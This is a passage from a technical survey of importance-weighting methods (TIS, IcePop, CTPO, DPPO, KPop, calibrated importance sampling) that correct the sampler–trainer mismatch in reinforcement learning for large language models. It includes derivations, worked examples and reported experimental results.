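Five months later, the same first author returned to token weights. Zheng, Lin and colleagues tested them on another fine-tuned version of the 30-billion-parameter model, with an 8-bit sampler and a 16-bit trainer. With one update per batch, the weights corrected only the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. Token weights capped at 5 gave the best scores and the most stable training. Dividing each response's loss by its length, as both GRPO and GSPO do, kept training stable but lowered the scores. Without the weights, training quickly collapsed. The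 experiment did not test the geometric mean as a weight, so the results are evidence against only GSPO's length normalization.

### The cumulative ratio and CTPO

The cumulative ratio multiplies the per-token ratios only up to the current token. Zhang and colleagues use it in *Cumulative Token Policy Optimization* (CTPO) and prove one result about its bias and one about its variance.

For bias, let $c_t=\rho_1\cdots\rho_t$ and suppose that the advantage $A_t$ depends only on the prefix and the current token. Weighting by $c_t$ turns the sampler's distribution over the first $t$ tokens into the trainer's, and the later tokens do not appear in the term at all. Hence

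$$\mathbb{E}_q[c_t\,A_t\,s_t]=\mathbb{E}_p[A_t\,s_t],$$

and the sum over all positions is the true policy gradient.

For variance, split the product into $w=c_t\,u_t$, where $u_t$ contains the ratios after token $t$. Whatever the first $t$ tokens are, $u_t$ averages 1 under the sampler. The law of total variance then gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(w)=\operatorname{Var}(c_t)+\mathbb{E}_q\big[c_t^2\operatorname{Var}(u_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_t)\big],$$

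so the product has the larger variance whenever the two policies still differ somewhere in the future. If $\chi^2$ is constant, the second moment of $c_t$ is $(1+\chi^2)^t$. In the example with $\chi^2=0.001$ and 4,096 tokens, a batch of 1,024 responses counts as about 930 at token 100, as 130 at token 2,048, and as the familiar 17 at the end. Early tokens gain enormously, and the last token gains nothing, because its cumulative ratio is the product.

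The bias result does not cover the way CTPO trains, however. Like GRPO, it gives every token of a response the same advantage. That advantage depends on the tokens after $t$, which the sampler wrote and the cumulative ratio leaves uncorrected. In expectation the term becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_q[c_t\,R(y)\,s_t]=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_t\sim p}\Big[s_t\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}\sim q}[R(y)]\Big],$$

which credits a token with the reward that the sampler would go on to earn. This is why the cumulative ratio gave 0.120 and not 0.144 for the first parameter of the two-token example. A critic that knew the trainer's success rate after a first *a*, 0.6, would restore the right value: $0.5\times1.2\times0.6\times0.4=0.144$. Zhang and colleagues trace their ratio to per-decision importance sampling, a method from 2000 that drops future terms with no bearing on the current decision. But when the only reward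 comes after the last token, every later token has a bearing on it. In practice, then, the cumulative ratio removes the prefix error and keeps the continuation error.

Clipping needs to change as well. The logarithm of $c_t$ is a sum of $t$ log-ratios, so if these are independent its standard deviation grows like $\sqrt t$. Measurements on Qwen3-4B at three points in training followed that curve closely. With a fixed permitted range of 0.5 to 5, almost no early tokens were clipped but up to 20 per cent of late ones were. CTPO therefore widens the range with position:

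$$e^{-0.025\sqrt t}\ \le\ c_t\ \le\ e^{0.05\sqrt t}.$$

The limits are 0.98 and 1.05 at the first token, 0.78 and 1.65 at the hundredth, and 0.20 and 24.5 at the 4,096th. These limits kept the clipped share at roughly 5 to 10 per cent throughout the response.

Zhang and colleagues trained two dense Qwen3 models to solve mathematics problems while writing and running Python code, with up to five rounds of execution and 8,000 tokens per response. They kept all settings apart from the ratio and its clip identical across methods. The scores are average percentages of correct answers on four competition benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem:

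| Method | Ratio | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 3.9 | 6.1 |
| GRPO | Token | 43.2 | 54.6 |
| GSPO | Geometric mean | 47.7 | 55.5 |
| CTPO, fixed clip | Cumulative | – | 55.7 |
| CTPO | Cumulative | 51.4 | 58.8 |

CTPO has the best average for both models. On the larger model, however, the cumulative ratio with a fixed clip only matches GSPO, so nearly all of CTPO's advantage over GSPO there comes from widening the clip limits. Most of that gain comes from AIME 2025, a benchmark with only 30 problems, where the score rose from 55.5 to 65.0. On the other three benchmarks, the wider limits added between 0.4 and 1.6 points, and on one of them, HMMT 2025, GRPO beat CTPO by 3.5. The experiment is reasonable evidence for clipping by position but weak evidence for using the cumulative ratio as a weight. It also addresses only staleness, because CTPO, like GSPO,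 treats the trainer's own earlier weights as the policy that generated the data.

A trainer can take the prefix into account without multiplying ratios. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps a running total of the divergence between the two policies along the prefix, weighting early tokens more heavily, and compares it with a budget that grows with response length. While the total is within budget, the method masks a token only if its own divergence exceeds a fixed threshold. Once the total exceeds the budget, the threshold shrinks, so the method masks tokens with even modest divergence. It never masks tokens whose probabilities the update would move back towards the sampler's. CTPO's limits widen with position regardless of the prefix, whereas this mask becomes stricter if the policies have already diverged on the prefix.

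## The case for a capped or masked weight on each token

The main reason to correct each token separately is that the sampler and the trainer assign nearly the same probability to most tokens. An 8-bit sampler with the average gap that Li, Zhou and Lan measured, 0.02 nats, produces mismatch ratios of around 0.98 or 1.02. A token needs a gap of 0.69 nats, about 35 times as large, to reach a cap of 2. A capped weight therefore equals the exact ratio for almost every token and differs only for outliers, where the exact ratio would make the gradient noisy. The correction also takes little compute, because the sampler outputs $q$, the trainer computes $p$, and the weight takes one division per token.

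### Truncated importance sampling

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed TIS for this mismatch after comparing vLLM with FSDP at identical weights. Some tokens had a probability of 1 in the sampler and 0 in the trainer. Such tokens do disproportionate harm because the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its logit (the number that the model converts into a probability) is 1 minus the trainer's probability, so it is largest where that probability is lowest. Suppose the sampler draws a token to which it gave a probability of 0.99. If the trainer gives the token the same probability, the derivative is $1-0.99=0.01$. If the trainer gives it 0.01 instead, the derivative is 0.99, and the token has 99 times as much influence on the update. Multiplying by the mismatch ratio, $0.01/0.99 \approx 0.0101$, brings its contribution back to 0.01.

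Yao and colleagues first tried to fix the sampler. They patched vLLM to return the probabilities it actually samples from and to compute its output layer with 32-bit numbers. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the patch reduced the gap between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities but did not eliminate it. The paper also compares the two engines on 512 training prompts. The largest gap in a response grew with the response's length and with how differently the two engines split the model across chips.

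They then corrected the gradient instead. For PPO and its relatives, TIS gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\min\Big(\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q},\,C\Big)\,\nabla\min\big(r_tA_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],\qquad r_t=\frac{p_\theta}{p_{\text{old}}},$$

which is the decoupled form with a cap on the mismatch ratio. The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model (one without experts), on 32 H100 chips with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The largest gap in probability between the engines was 1.0, and TIS improved the results. By 22 August 2025, 17 days after the first version of the post, five training libraries had adopted TIS: verl, slime, OAT, SkyRL and OpenRLHF.

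The benefit of TIS depends on the size of the mismatch. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a smaller mismatch, TIS neither helped nor hurt. Yao and colleagues also found that the mismatch may be negligible on simple tasks, even for the 32-billion-parameter model, which they trained with PPO on GSM8K's grade-school word problems.

In a comparison with three alternatives on the same benchmark, using a model with 0.5 billion parameters, only TIS worked consistently. Plain recomputation, which ignores the mismatch ratio, could end in entropy collapse, where the model's choices lose their variety. The bypass form used the clip for a purpose it was not designed for. The uncapped ratio amplified gradient noise.

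An uncapped ratio can add a lot of noise. In later measurements on a mixture-of-experts model, reported in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the squared mismatch ratio averaged more than 20 after reinforcement learning, compared with 1 for identical engines. At that level, the effective sample size is at most about 6 per cent of the batch. Nearly all of the noise comes from the few tokens with very large ratios, so a cap removes most of it without changing the weights of other tokens.

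### Why PPO's clip misses numerical outliers

PPO's existing limit on ratios covers the mismatch only if the denominator is the probability the sampler assigned. If the trainer recomputes the denominator instead, the ratio is exactly 1 at the first update on a batch, and later updates change it only as the trainer's policy changes. The ratio therefore excludes the numerical discrepancy, as Li, Zhou and Lan show, and a system that takes one step per batch never clips anything.

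With bypass, the denominator is $q$, so the ratio that PPO clips includes the mismatch, but clipping stops only some of the outliers. Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.9 at the same weights, so the ratio is 900. With $\epsilon=0.2$ and an advantage of $+1$, PPO's objective is $\min(900,\,1.2)=1.2$, which is constant, so the token contributes no gradient. With an advantage of $-1$, the objective is $\min(-900,\,-1.2)=-900$, so the clip has no effect and the token enters the update with a weight of 900.

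This asymmetry makes sense for an update ratio. A ratio far above 1 on a token with negative advantage means that recent steps have made a bad token more likely, and a strong gradient reverses that change. With a numerical outlier, the ratio was already 900 before the first training step, so there is no such change to reverse. The full ratio would still be right on average, since the sampler draws the token only once in a thousand times. But the clip discards the outliers with positive advantage and keeps those with negative advantage, leaving rare, very large updates that all lower the token's probability.

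*CPGD* (2025) and *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) identify the same gap in PPO's clip. *CPGD* warns that poor samples can dominate the gradient and make it explode. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* adds that GRPO is more exposed than PPO, because a good critic rarely assigns a large negative advantage to a useful token, whereas GRPO penalises every token of a wrong answer equally, including the sensible ones.

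Bypass also clips too much, as with the earlier token whose ratio was 1.65. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the ratio already contains the mismatch before the update has changed any weights. TIS avoids both faults by capping the mismatch ratio, whatever the sign of the advantage, and clipping the update ratio.

### Sampling with 8-bit numbers

If a token weight can compensate for the mismatch, a system can use a faster, less exact sampler. Sampling took about 70 per cent of the training time in the 32-billion-parameter experiment, so a sampler that ran 1.5 times as fast would shorten training by almost a quarter. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) built FlashRL, a package that lets vLLM sample with 8-bit integers (INT8) or 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8) while the trainer uses 16-bit precision.

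Without TIS, the 8-bit samplers significantly reduced accuracy. With TIS, the 32-billion-parameter model did as well on competition mathematics with an INT8 sampler as with a 16-bit sampler, and better than it did with a 16-bit sampler and no correction. On GSM8K, TIS worked with both 8-bit formats, although INT8 caused the larger divergence.

*FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea at NVIDIA on longer responses of up to 20,000 tokens. The team took only one step on each sampled response, so that staleness would not affect the comparison, and capped the weights at 2. For the dense model Qwen3-8B-Base, training with an FP8 sampler and TIS closely followed training with a 16-bit sampler in reward and in accuracy on AIME 2024. Without TIS, accuracy was noticeably lower. The mismatch grew when the attention cache (the model's record of earlier tokens) and the attention computation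 also used 8 bits, but with TIS, accuracy still followed the general trend of the 16-bit run. NVIDIA reports the same result with GRPO. Sampling became up to 44 per cent faster.

In a first experiment on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the FP8 sampler with TIS again matched the 16-bit one, though the divergence between sampler and trainer kept rising with both samplers. A second experiment used larger batches and Megatron in place of FSDP. With an FP8 sampler and a 16-bit trainer, the divergence climbed, then jumped above 5 near step 700. Accuracy and response length fell, and the run effectively failed. Two other runs with the same cap stayed stable, one using 16 bits in both programs and the other using 8 bits in both. Since the three runs shared the same correction but differed in the size of the mismatch, the crash is fairly good evidence that a capped token weight can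 fail when the mismatch grows large enough. Qiu and colleagues conclude that TIS alone may be insufficient for mixture-of-experts models with mixed precision.

Divergence can rise even when something other than mismatch causes a collapse. In another run with 8 bits in both programs, training failed after about 500 steps, and the divergence rose to 0.25. Qiu and colleagues traced this failure to gradients that exceeded the range of the trainer's number format, a problem that no importance weight could have prevented.

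*QuRL* (2026) also reports that training with the decoupled objective and a quantised sampler collapses in long runs, as the divergence between the two policies grows exponentially.

### IcePop's two-sided mask

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), working at Ant Group, set out to stabilise mixture-of-experts models in particular. They compared two of these models with the dense Qwen3-4B and found that the gap between engines was usually larger with experts. It was more widely spread at later positions in a response, and it grew during training until earlier positions were affected too. Their remedy, *IcePop*, is a form of MIS. It replaces the mismatch ratio $k=p_{\text{old}}/q$ with

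$$M(k)=\begin{cases}k & \text{if } 0.5\le k\le5,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and leaves PPO's clip on the update ratio in place.

At a ratio of 3, IcePop is less restrictive than a cap at 2 because it keeps the full weight. At a ratio of 0.3, the cap changes nothing, while IcePop drops the token. The Ling Team (2025), in *Every Step Evolves*, objects that TIS still learns from tokens on which the engines disagree badly, though with a reduced coefficient. The team reports that these small disturbances build up until benchmark scores stop improving.

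A theorem in *Every Step Evolves* describes how such a build-up could happen. Let $\delta_n$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the engines after $n$ updates of step size $\mu$. Assume that the bias in the gradient raises the divergence at a rate of at least $c\,\delta_n$, and that everything else lowers it at a rate of at most $\kappa$. Then

$$\delta_{n+1}\ \ge\ (1+c\mu)\,\delta_n-\kappa\mu.$$

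Once $\delta_n$ reaches $2\kappa/c$, the loss $\kappa\mu$ is at most half of the growth $c\mu\,\delta_n$. From then on the divergence grows exponentially, by a factor of at least $1+c\mu/2$ at every step. However, the theorem's first assumption is that the bias widens the mismatch, so the theorem establishes only how fast this happens. The rising divergence that Zhao and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues measured is better evidence that something like this growth occurs.

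The Ling Team compared IcePop with TIS and with uncorrected GRPO on Ring-mini-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 16.8 billion parameters, 0.75 billion of them active per token. On AIME 2025, with 64 attempts per problem, IcePop improved the starting score of 63 per cent by over 14 per cent and finished 6 per cent ahead of TIS in relative terms. The team then used IcePop to train Ring-1T, which has a trillion parameters. With plain GRPO, the gradient norm and the gap between engines grew rapidly, and IcePop largely prevented both increases. There was no TIS run at that scale, so the direct evidence for masking over capping comes from the small model. The team acknowledges that IcePop leaves the underlying numerical differences in place and that they could still cause instability.

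Other developers have found IcePop's mask useful in large runs. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) applies it with the same limits and calls it critical, because unaddressed mismatch could crash a run several days in. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses it alongside PPO's clip. Unlike the clip, IcePop acts on the mismatch ratio and ignores the sign of the advantage. The report describes the difference as capping a ratio versus dropping a token, but a clipped token also contributes nothing to the gradient.

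### The bias that a limit brings back

A cap reduces noise by giving up some of the correction. In expectation, each token counts with its sampling probability times its weight, which under a cap is

$$q\,\min\Big(\frac pq,\,C\Big)=\min(p,\,Cq).$$

The correct value is $p$, so the value for a token with $p>Cq$ is too small by $p-Cq$. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* derives the corresponding result for a ratio limited both above and below.

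The outlier with a ratio of 900 shows what this does to an update. We can treat all the other tokens at its prefix as a single token with $q=0.999$ and $p=0.1$, which gives a ratio of 0.1. If a single parameter sets the trainer's probability of the outlier through the logistic function, the score is $0.1$ for the outlier and $-0.9$ for the others. The table gives the expected update to that parameter when every token, only the outlier, or only the other tokens have an advantage of 1.

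| Rule | All tokens (correct: 0) | Only the outlier (correct: 0.090) | Only the others (correct: −0.090) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weighting | −0.899 | 0.0001 | −0.899 |
| Cap at 2 | −0.090 | 0.0002 | −0.090 |
| IcePop, 0.5 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full ratio | 0 | 0.090 | −0.090 |

The first column shows the drift. The cap removes nine-tenths of it by giving the right weight to the tokens the sampler draws too often, but it does almost nothing for the token the sampler draws too rarely. IcePop removes all of the drift here because both ratios fall outside its range, but the model then learns nothing at this prefix.

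Masking can also create drift where a cap would leave none. If the sampler gives two tokens probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 at some prefix, and the trainer gives them 0.98 and 0.02, the ratios are 1.03 and 0.4. A cap at 2 changes neither ratio, so the drift is zero. IcePop discards the second token, and the first alone leaves a drift of $0.98\times0.02\approx0.02$. Without any weights the drift would be $-0.03$, so the mask only reduces its size from 0.03 to 0.02 and reverses its sign.

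Yu and colleagues make a related case for limiting only large ratios. A ratio below 1 has a square below 1 and cannot make the variance explode, so changing it adds bias without removing the cause of high variance. This argument is sound if the trainer's probabilities are trustworthy. IcePop makes more sense if an extreme ratio in either direction means the trainer sent the token through the wrong experts, since the score is then as doubtful as the ratio. *Stale but Stable* (2026) objects that masking ignores the direction of the update, so it may discard tokens whose gradients would have brought the two policies closer together.

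With either capping or masking, the size of the bias depends on how many tokens exceed the limit and which ones. A fixed limit mainly affects low-probability tokens, so several groups have made the limit depend on the token's probability.

### The token weight as a first-order approximation

A bias at outliers would matter little if the token ratio were otherwise a good substitute for the weight of the whole response. Zheng, Lin and colleagues argue that it is, because token weighting is a first-order approximation of the exact objective when numerical differences and staleness are both small. On this view, the mismatch weight is part of the objective, so omitting it changes the objective. The clip, by contrast, keeps the update ratio in the range where the approximation holds.

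In one series of experiments on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, token weights capped at 5 worked best when each batch was used for only one update, which avoided staleness. Training without the weights collapsed, and the model's entropy dropped sharply. Each update used 1,024 responses of up to 32,768 tokens, and the whole series took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. Making the trainer reuse the sampler's choice of experts reduced the mismatch, but it did not improve on the capped weights or prevent the collapse when the weights were removed.

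These results support the token weight more firmly than the theory behind it. The approximation holds only when $T\chi^2$ is well below 1. With the $\chi^2$ of 0.0004 estimated earlier for an 8-bit sampler, $T\chi^2$ would be about 13 for the longest responses and 4 for a response of 10,000 tokens, so the neglected terms would be large. Token weights may have worked anyway because the rounding errors behind those terms were only weakly related to the reward.

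Zheng and colleagues also tested the capped token weight on stale data, splitting larger batches into two, four or eight successive updates. With two or four updates, training collapsed early unless the trainer also clipped the update ratio and held the choice of experts fixed. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) separates the two uses of the update ratio in PPO, as a weight and as the basis for clipping. Setting the weight to 1 while still clipping on the ratio did not harm stability in common settings, but keeping the weight and removing the clip made training unstable. This suggests that, when data is stale, limiting the updates matters more than reweighting them. It is not evidence against TIS, which weights by the mismatch ratio instead of the update ratio.

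Limits on single tokens can also fail when the data are very stale. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) tried caps and masks with thresholds of 2 and 8 in highly asynchronous training, and found the token-level versions unstable and sensitive to the threshold. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) offers an explanation. Shortly before a collapse, tokens appear that have negative advantage and a ratio below a tiny threshold such as 0.0001. Masking those tokens did not prevent the collapse, but masking the tokens that followed them did. The later tokens continued a prefix that the current policy would almost never have written, but a token-level rule kept them because their own ratios were unremarkable. *INTELLECT-3* covers this case by discarding an entire response if any token in it has a ratio below 0.00001.

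*Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) reports an asynchronous experiment in which the IcePop mask did worse than no mask. On a multi-turn version of GSM8K, the IcePop run broke down at step 156, while plain GRPO kept its entropy under control until step 271. The share of tokens that IcePop masked swung between 0.01 and 30 per cent. The mask is meant for rare numerical faults, so it cannot have been working as intended at the upper end of that range.

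*GLM-5* (2026) describes a working asynchronous system that uses masking. It applies a two-sided mask to the ratio of the trainer's current probability to the sampler's, so a single limit covers both mismatch and staleness. This avoids the extra pass needed to separate the two. The system also drops samples that have become too off-policy.

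## The case for thresholds that depend on token probability

A fixed limit on the ratio $p/q$ acts mostly on improbable tokens, partly because the trainer's probability $p$ cannot exceed 1, so the ratio cannot exceed $1/q$, where $q$ is the sampler's probability. With a cap of 2, a token with $q$ above 0.5 can never reach the cap, while a token with $q=0.001$ reaches it when $p$ is only 0.002.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that PPO's clip restricts the wrong updates. Suppose training raises one token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 and lowers another's from 0.99 to 0.80. The first token's ratio is 100, far outside the clip range, even though its probability rose by only about 1 percentage point. The second token's probability fell by 19 points, but its ratio of 0.81 is just inside the usual range. Numerical noise also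 affected the ratio more than the difference in probability. When both engines ran Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with identical weights, the ratio was highly volatile for improbable tokens, while the difference in probability was more stable.

To see whether this slows learning, Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO and switched off the clip for tokens with a sampler probability below 0.1. Learning became substantially faster. Removing only the upper limit kept the model's choices varied but sped up learning only a little, and removing only the lower limit gave a fast start followed by entropy collapse. Removing both worked best. The tokens that the ordinary clip blocked mostly had probabilities below 0.15. In a run with Qwen3-4B-Base, the 50 most frequently clipped tokens included digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Thus", which Qi and colleagues take as a sign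 that the clip obstructs reasoning. That list is weaker evidence than the training runs because it ranks tokens by raw count and also includes very common tokens such as "the" and the comma.

A fixed cap still makes sense for controlling noise, because most of the noise comes from large ratios, which occur only on tokens to which the sampler assigned low probability. The objection to fixed thresholds is more convincing when they are used to drop tokens.

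### DPPO: masking by the probability that moved

The total variation distance between trainer and sampler at a prefix is half the average of $|r-1|$ over the sampler's tokens, where $r=p_\theta/q$. PPO's clip looks at $|r-1|$ for the one token drawn, which is a very noisy estimate of that average. *Divergence proximal policy optimization* (DPPO), the method that Qi and colleagues propose, uses a different estimate. It lumps all tokens other than the sampled one together, so that each policy has two outcomes, and computes the distance between these simplified distributions:

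$$D_t=|p_\theta-q|.$$

The gradient for the token is then $M_t\,r_tA_ts_t$, with the mask

$$M_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } D_t>\delta \text{ and } (A_t>0,\ r_t>1 \ \text{ or }\ A_t<0,\ r_t<1),\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Like PPO's clip, the mask blocks only updates that would move the token's probability further from the sampler's. Since $D_t=q\,|r_t-1|$, a threshold of $\delta$ on $D_t$ lets the ratio differ from 1 by up to $\delta/q$. With $\delta=0.2$, a rewarded token with $q=0.1$ can reach a ratio of 3, and one with $q=0.0001$ can reach 2,001. If a penalised token has $q$ below 0.2, its probability can fall to zero without triggering the mask.

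A second version replaces the distance with the two-outcome Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$q\log\frac{q}{p_\theta}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p_\theta}$$

and a threshold of 0.05. Neither measure can exceed its counterpart over the full vocabulary, so both may miss a shift among the tokens that were lumped together. In practice this seems to matter little. Qi and colleagues also tried tracking the 20 most probable tokens separately, and the results were about the same.

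The two versions differ on the example above. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 has a distance of 0.19, which is within the threshold of 0.2, but a KL divergence of 0.18, which is well over the threshold of 0.05. The distance version with $\delta=0.2$ is almost never stricter than PPO's clip with $\epsilon=0.2$, because $\delta/q$ is at least 0.2. Its advantage in the large experiments must therefore come almost entirely from looser limits on improbable tokens rather than tighter limits on probable ones.

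Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 on 1,460 mathematics problems it was known to be able to solve. A stable method should therefore approach 100 per cent accuracy. The trainer took four gradient steps per batch in 16-bit precision (BF16). Both versions of DPPO came close to a perfect score and kept the mismatch low. A policy gradient weighted by the full ratio, with no mask, collapsed as the mismatch grew.

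The KL version of DPPO also collapsed when its mask measured movement from the trainer's recomputed probabilities, as in the decoupled form, instead of the sampler's. This was presumably because the recomputed reference leaves out the numerical gap between the sampler and the trainer. Using the sampler's probabilities also avoids an extra pass through the trainer, which Qi and colleagues estimate takes about 25 per cent of the training compute.

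Qi and colleagues then looked for the smallest mask that would prevent the collapse seen in the unmasked run. It was enough to mask only tokens with negative advantage whose probability had fallen at least 0.5 below the sampler's, and these made up at most 0.5 per cent of the updates. Raising the threshold to 0.8 did not prevent the collapse. They suggest that penalising a token to which the model assigns high probability may damage its existing knowledge. The experiment identifies which updates were harmful in this test, but this explanation for the harm remains a guess.

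Larger experiments on about 13,000 mathematics problems compared DPPO with GRPO and with an unmasked, capped policy gradient in five configurations, including a dense 8-billion-parameter model and several versions of the 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. In all five, DPPO learned faster and reached higher final scores on AIME 2024 and 2025. On the mixture-of-experts base model, DPPO did better without routing replay than the other methods did with it. Thresholds between 0.10 and 0.20 for the distance, or between 0.05 and 0.15 for the KL divergence, gave similar results.

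DPPO also did better than GRPO when a learned reward model replaced the automatic check. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a length-adjusted win rate of 59.4 per cent before training, 77.1 per cent after GRPO and 80.9 per cent after DPPO. verl's *Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO)* documents both versions as options in the library.

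The trainer in these experiments took several steps per batch, so the results combine the effects of staleness and numerical mismatch. DPPO's mask does not limit the weight of the tokens it keeps, and the large runs capped the ratio at 5 for every method. Those runs are therefore evidence for a better mask combined with a loose cap.

### KPop: a two-outcome divergence between engines

Several of IcePop's developers later found that its fixed range could miss a growing problem. In *KPop*, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026) reported that IcePop masked fewer tokens as training went on, while the gap between the engines widened and optimisation became less stable. The outcome was also sensitive to the exact range. Yu and colleagues saw the opposite trend in much shorter runs, where every rule they tested acted on under 1 per cent of tokens at first and on more later. The shrinking mask may therefore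 be particular to some models or to long training.

*KPop* keeps the full mismatch ratio as the weight but changes the test for masking. It treats the vocabulary as two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else, and computes the divergence in both directions. Writing

$$d(a,b)=a\log\frac ab+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b},$$

it applies the rule

$$\text{weight}=\begin{cases}p/q & \text{if } \max\{d(p,q),\,d(q,p)\}\le\phi,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

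with $\phi=2$ by default. Here $p$ and $q$ come from the two engines at the same weights, whereas DPPO uses the trainer's current probability.

With a threshold of 2, KPop is very permissive for improbable tokens. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.99, KPop drops it once the trainer's probability is below about 0.42, which is close to IcePop's cutoff of 0.495. If the sampler gave it 0.001, KPop keeps it until the trainer's probability exceeds about 0.39, and just below that point its weight in the update is 386. These large weights probably explain the gradient norms that Yu and colleagues measured on a small mixture-of-experts model. The norm peaked at 29 on average with KPop and at 70 with the full ratio, but stayed below 4 with IcePop and with a cap of 2.

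KPop is also sensitive to rounding. Yu and colleagues found that in single precision, a probability that rounds to exactly 1 makes the divergence infinite or undefined, and the software then discards the token. This error removed about a fifth of all tokens, most of which both engines had given a probability at or near 1. After correction, the mask removed 0.45 per cent of the same tokens. An uncorrected implementation therefore applies a very different rule from the published one.

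The largest model associated with KPop is Ring-2.6-1T, with a trillion parameters. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ling and Ring 2.6 Technical Report*, present KPop as the framework that made its training stable and attribute the efficiency gain to asynchronous scheduling. The model card, inclusionAI's *Ring-2.6-1T*, instead credits asynchronous training with IcePop, so Ring's success is poor evidence for one mask over the other.

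### Calibrated importance sampling

Yu and colleagues take the complaint about fixed limits back to where the mismatch arises. The two engines compute slightly different logits. Let $\varepsilon$ be the resulting difference in log-odds for the sampled token:

$$\varepsilon=\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Then $(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}=p\,(1-q)/q$, and adding $p$ gives $p/q$. The mismatch ratio $k=p/q$ is therefore exactly

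$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

The identity separates the mismatch between the engines, $e^\varepsilon$, from the probability the trainer assigns to the token, $p$. The ratio is nearly $e^\varepsilon$ when $p$ is small, but when $p is close to 1, the factor $1-p$ reduces the effect of the mismatch almost to zero.

This is more than a change of variables because $\varepsilon$ varies far less with confidence than $\log k$ does. Yu and colleagues measured $\varepsilon$ on 12.3 million tokens from Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B-Chat, a mixture-of-experts model, before any reinforcement learning. They sorted the tokens into 18 bins by the trainer's uncertainty $1-p$, from about 0.0000015 to 0.68. The median of $\varepsilon$ stayed within 0.006 of zero in every bin, and its typical deviation varied only between 0.157 and 0.288, while the typical deviation of $\log k$ varied by a factor of about 320,000. In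 the logs of later training runs, which used a different pair of engines, the typical deviation varied by a factor of 1.8 to 2.7 for $\varepsilon$ and 150 to 220 for $\log k$.

The finding is solid for ordinary tokens. However, the median deviation describes the middle of the distribution, while a threshold acts on extreme values of $\varepsilon$. Yu and colleagues also report a correlation of $-0.028$ between $\varepsilon$ and the logarithm of the uncertainty, but this is a poor guide to spread because positive and negative values cancel. The correlation for $|\varepsilon|$ is more relevant, and it is also small, at $-0.12$.

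Extreme values of $\varepsilon$ are much more common in mixture-of-experts models. Its absolute value exceeded 1 on 1.13 per cent of tokens in the mixture-of-experts model and on 0.028 per cent in a dense one, and the largest absolute values were 19.4 and 2.1, respectively. The two engines chose different experts in 3.7 of 24 layers on average. The noise in the logits grew with the number of such layers, but even where the engines chose the same experts in all 24, its standard deviation was three times that in the dense model. Different routing earlier in the response may account for some of this excess.

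*Calibrated importance sampling* (CIS) limits the disagreement instead of the ratio. It caps $e^\varepsilon$ at $1+\lambda$, which by the identity is the same as giving the token the weight

$$\min\{k,\ 1+\lambda(1-p)\}.$$

The cap on the ratio thus tightens as the trainer becomes more confident. The default is $\lambda=2.3$, so CIS truncates whenever the trainer's odds for the token are more than 3.3 times the sampler's. For example, let $e^\varepsilon=4$:

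| Trainer's probability | Sampler's probability | Full ratio | Cap at 2 | CIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.027 | 3.70 | 2.00 | 3.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.961 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.023 |

The mismatch between the engines is the same in all three rows. A cap of 2 almost halves the weight of the improbable token and doesn't change the weight of the probable one. CIS truncates the weight in every row, but it reduces the improbable token's weight less than the cap of 2 does. Its cap is above 2 whenever $p$ is below 0.565.

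When $p$ is extremely close to 1, the cap becomes narrower than the precision with which the system stores log-probabilities, so CIS would truncate rounding errors. Yu and colleagues therefore replace $1-p$ with 0.005 wherever $1-p$ is smaller.

The rules in this section differ most in how large a ratio they leave untouched:

| Rule | $q=0.001$ | $q=0.1$ | $q=0.5$ | $q=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
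| Cap at 2 | 2 | 2 | no limit | no limit |
| IcePop, 0.5 to 5 | 5 | 5 | no limit | no limit |
| DPPO, distance 0.2, positive advantage | 201 | 3 | 1.4 | no limit |
| KPop, $\phi=2$ | 386 | 9.2 | 1.99 | no limit |
| CIS, $\lambda=2.3$ | 3.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.07 |

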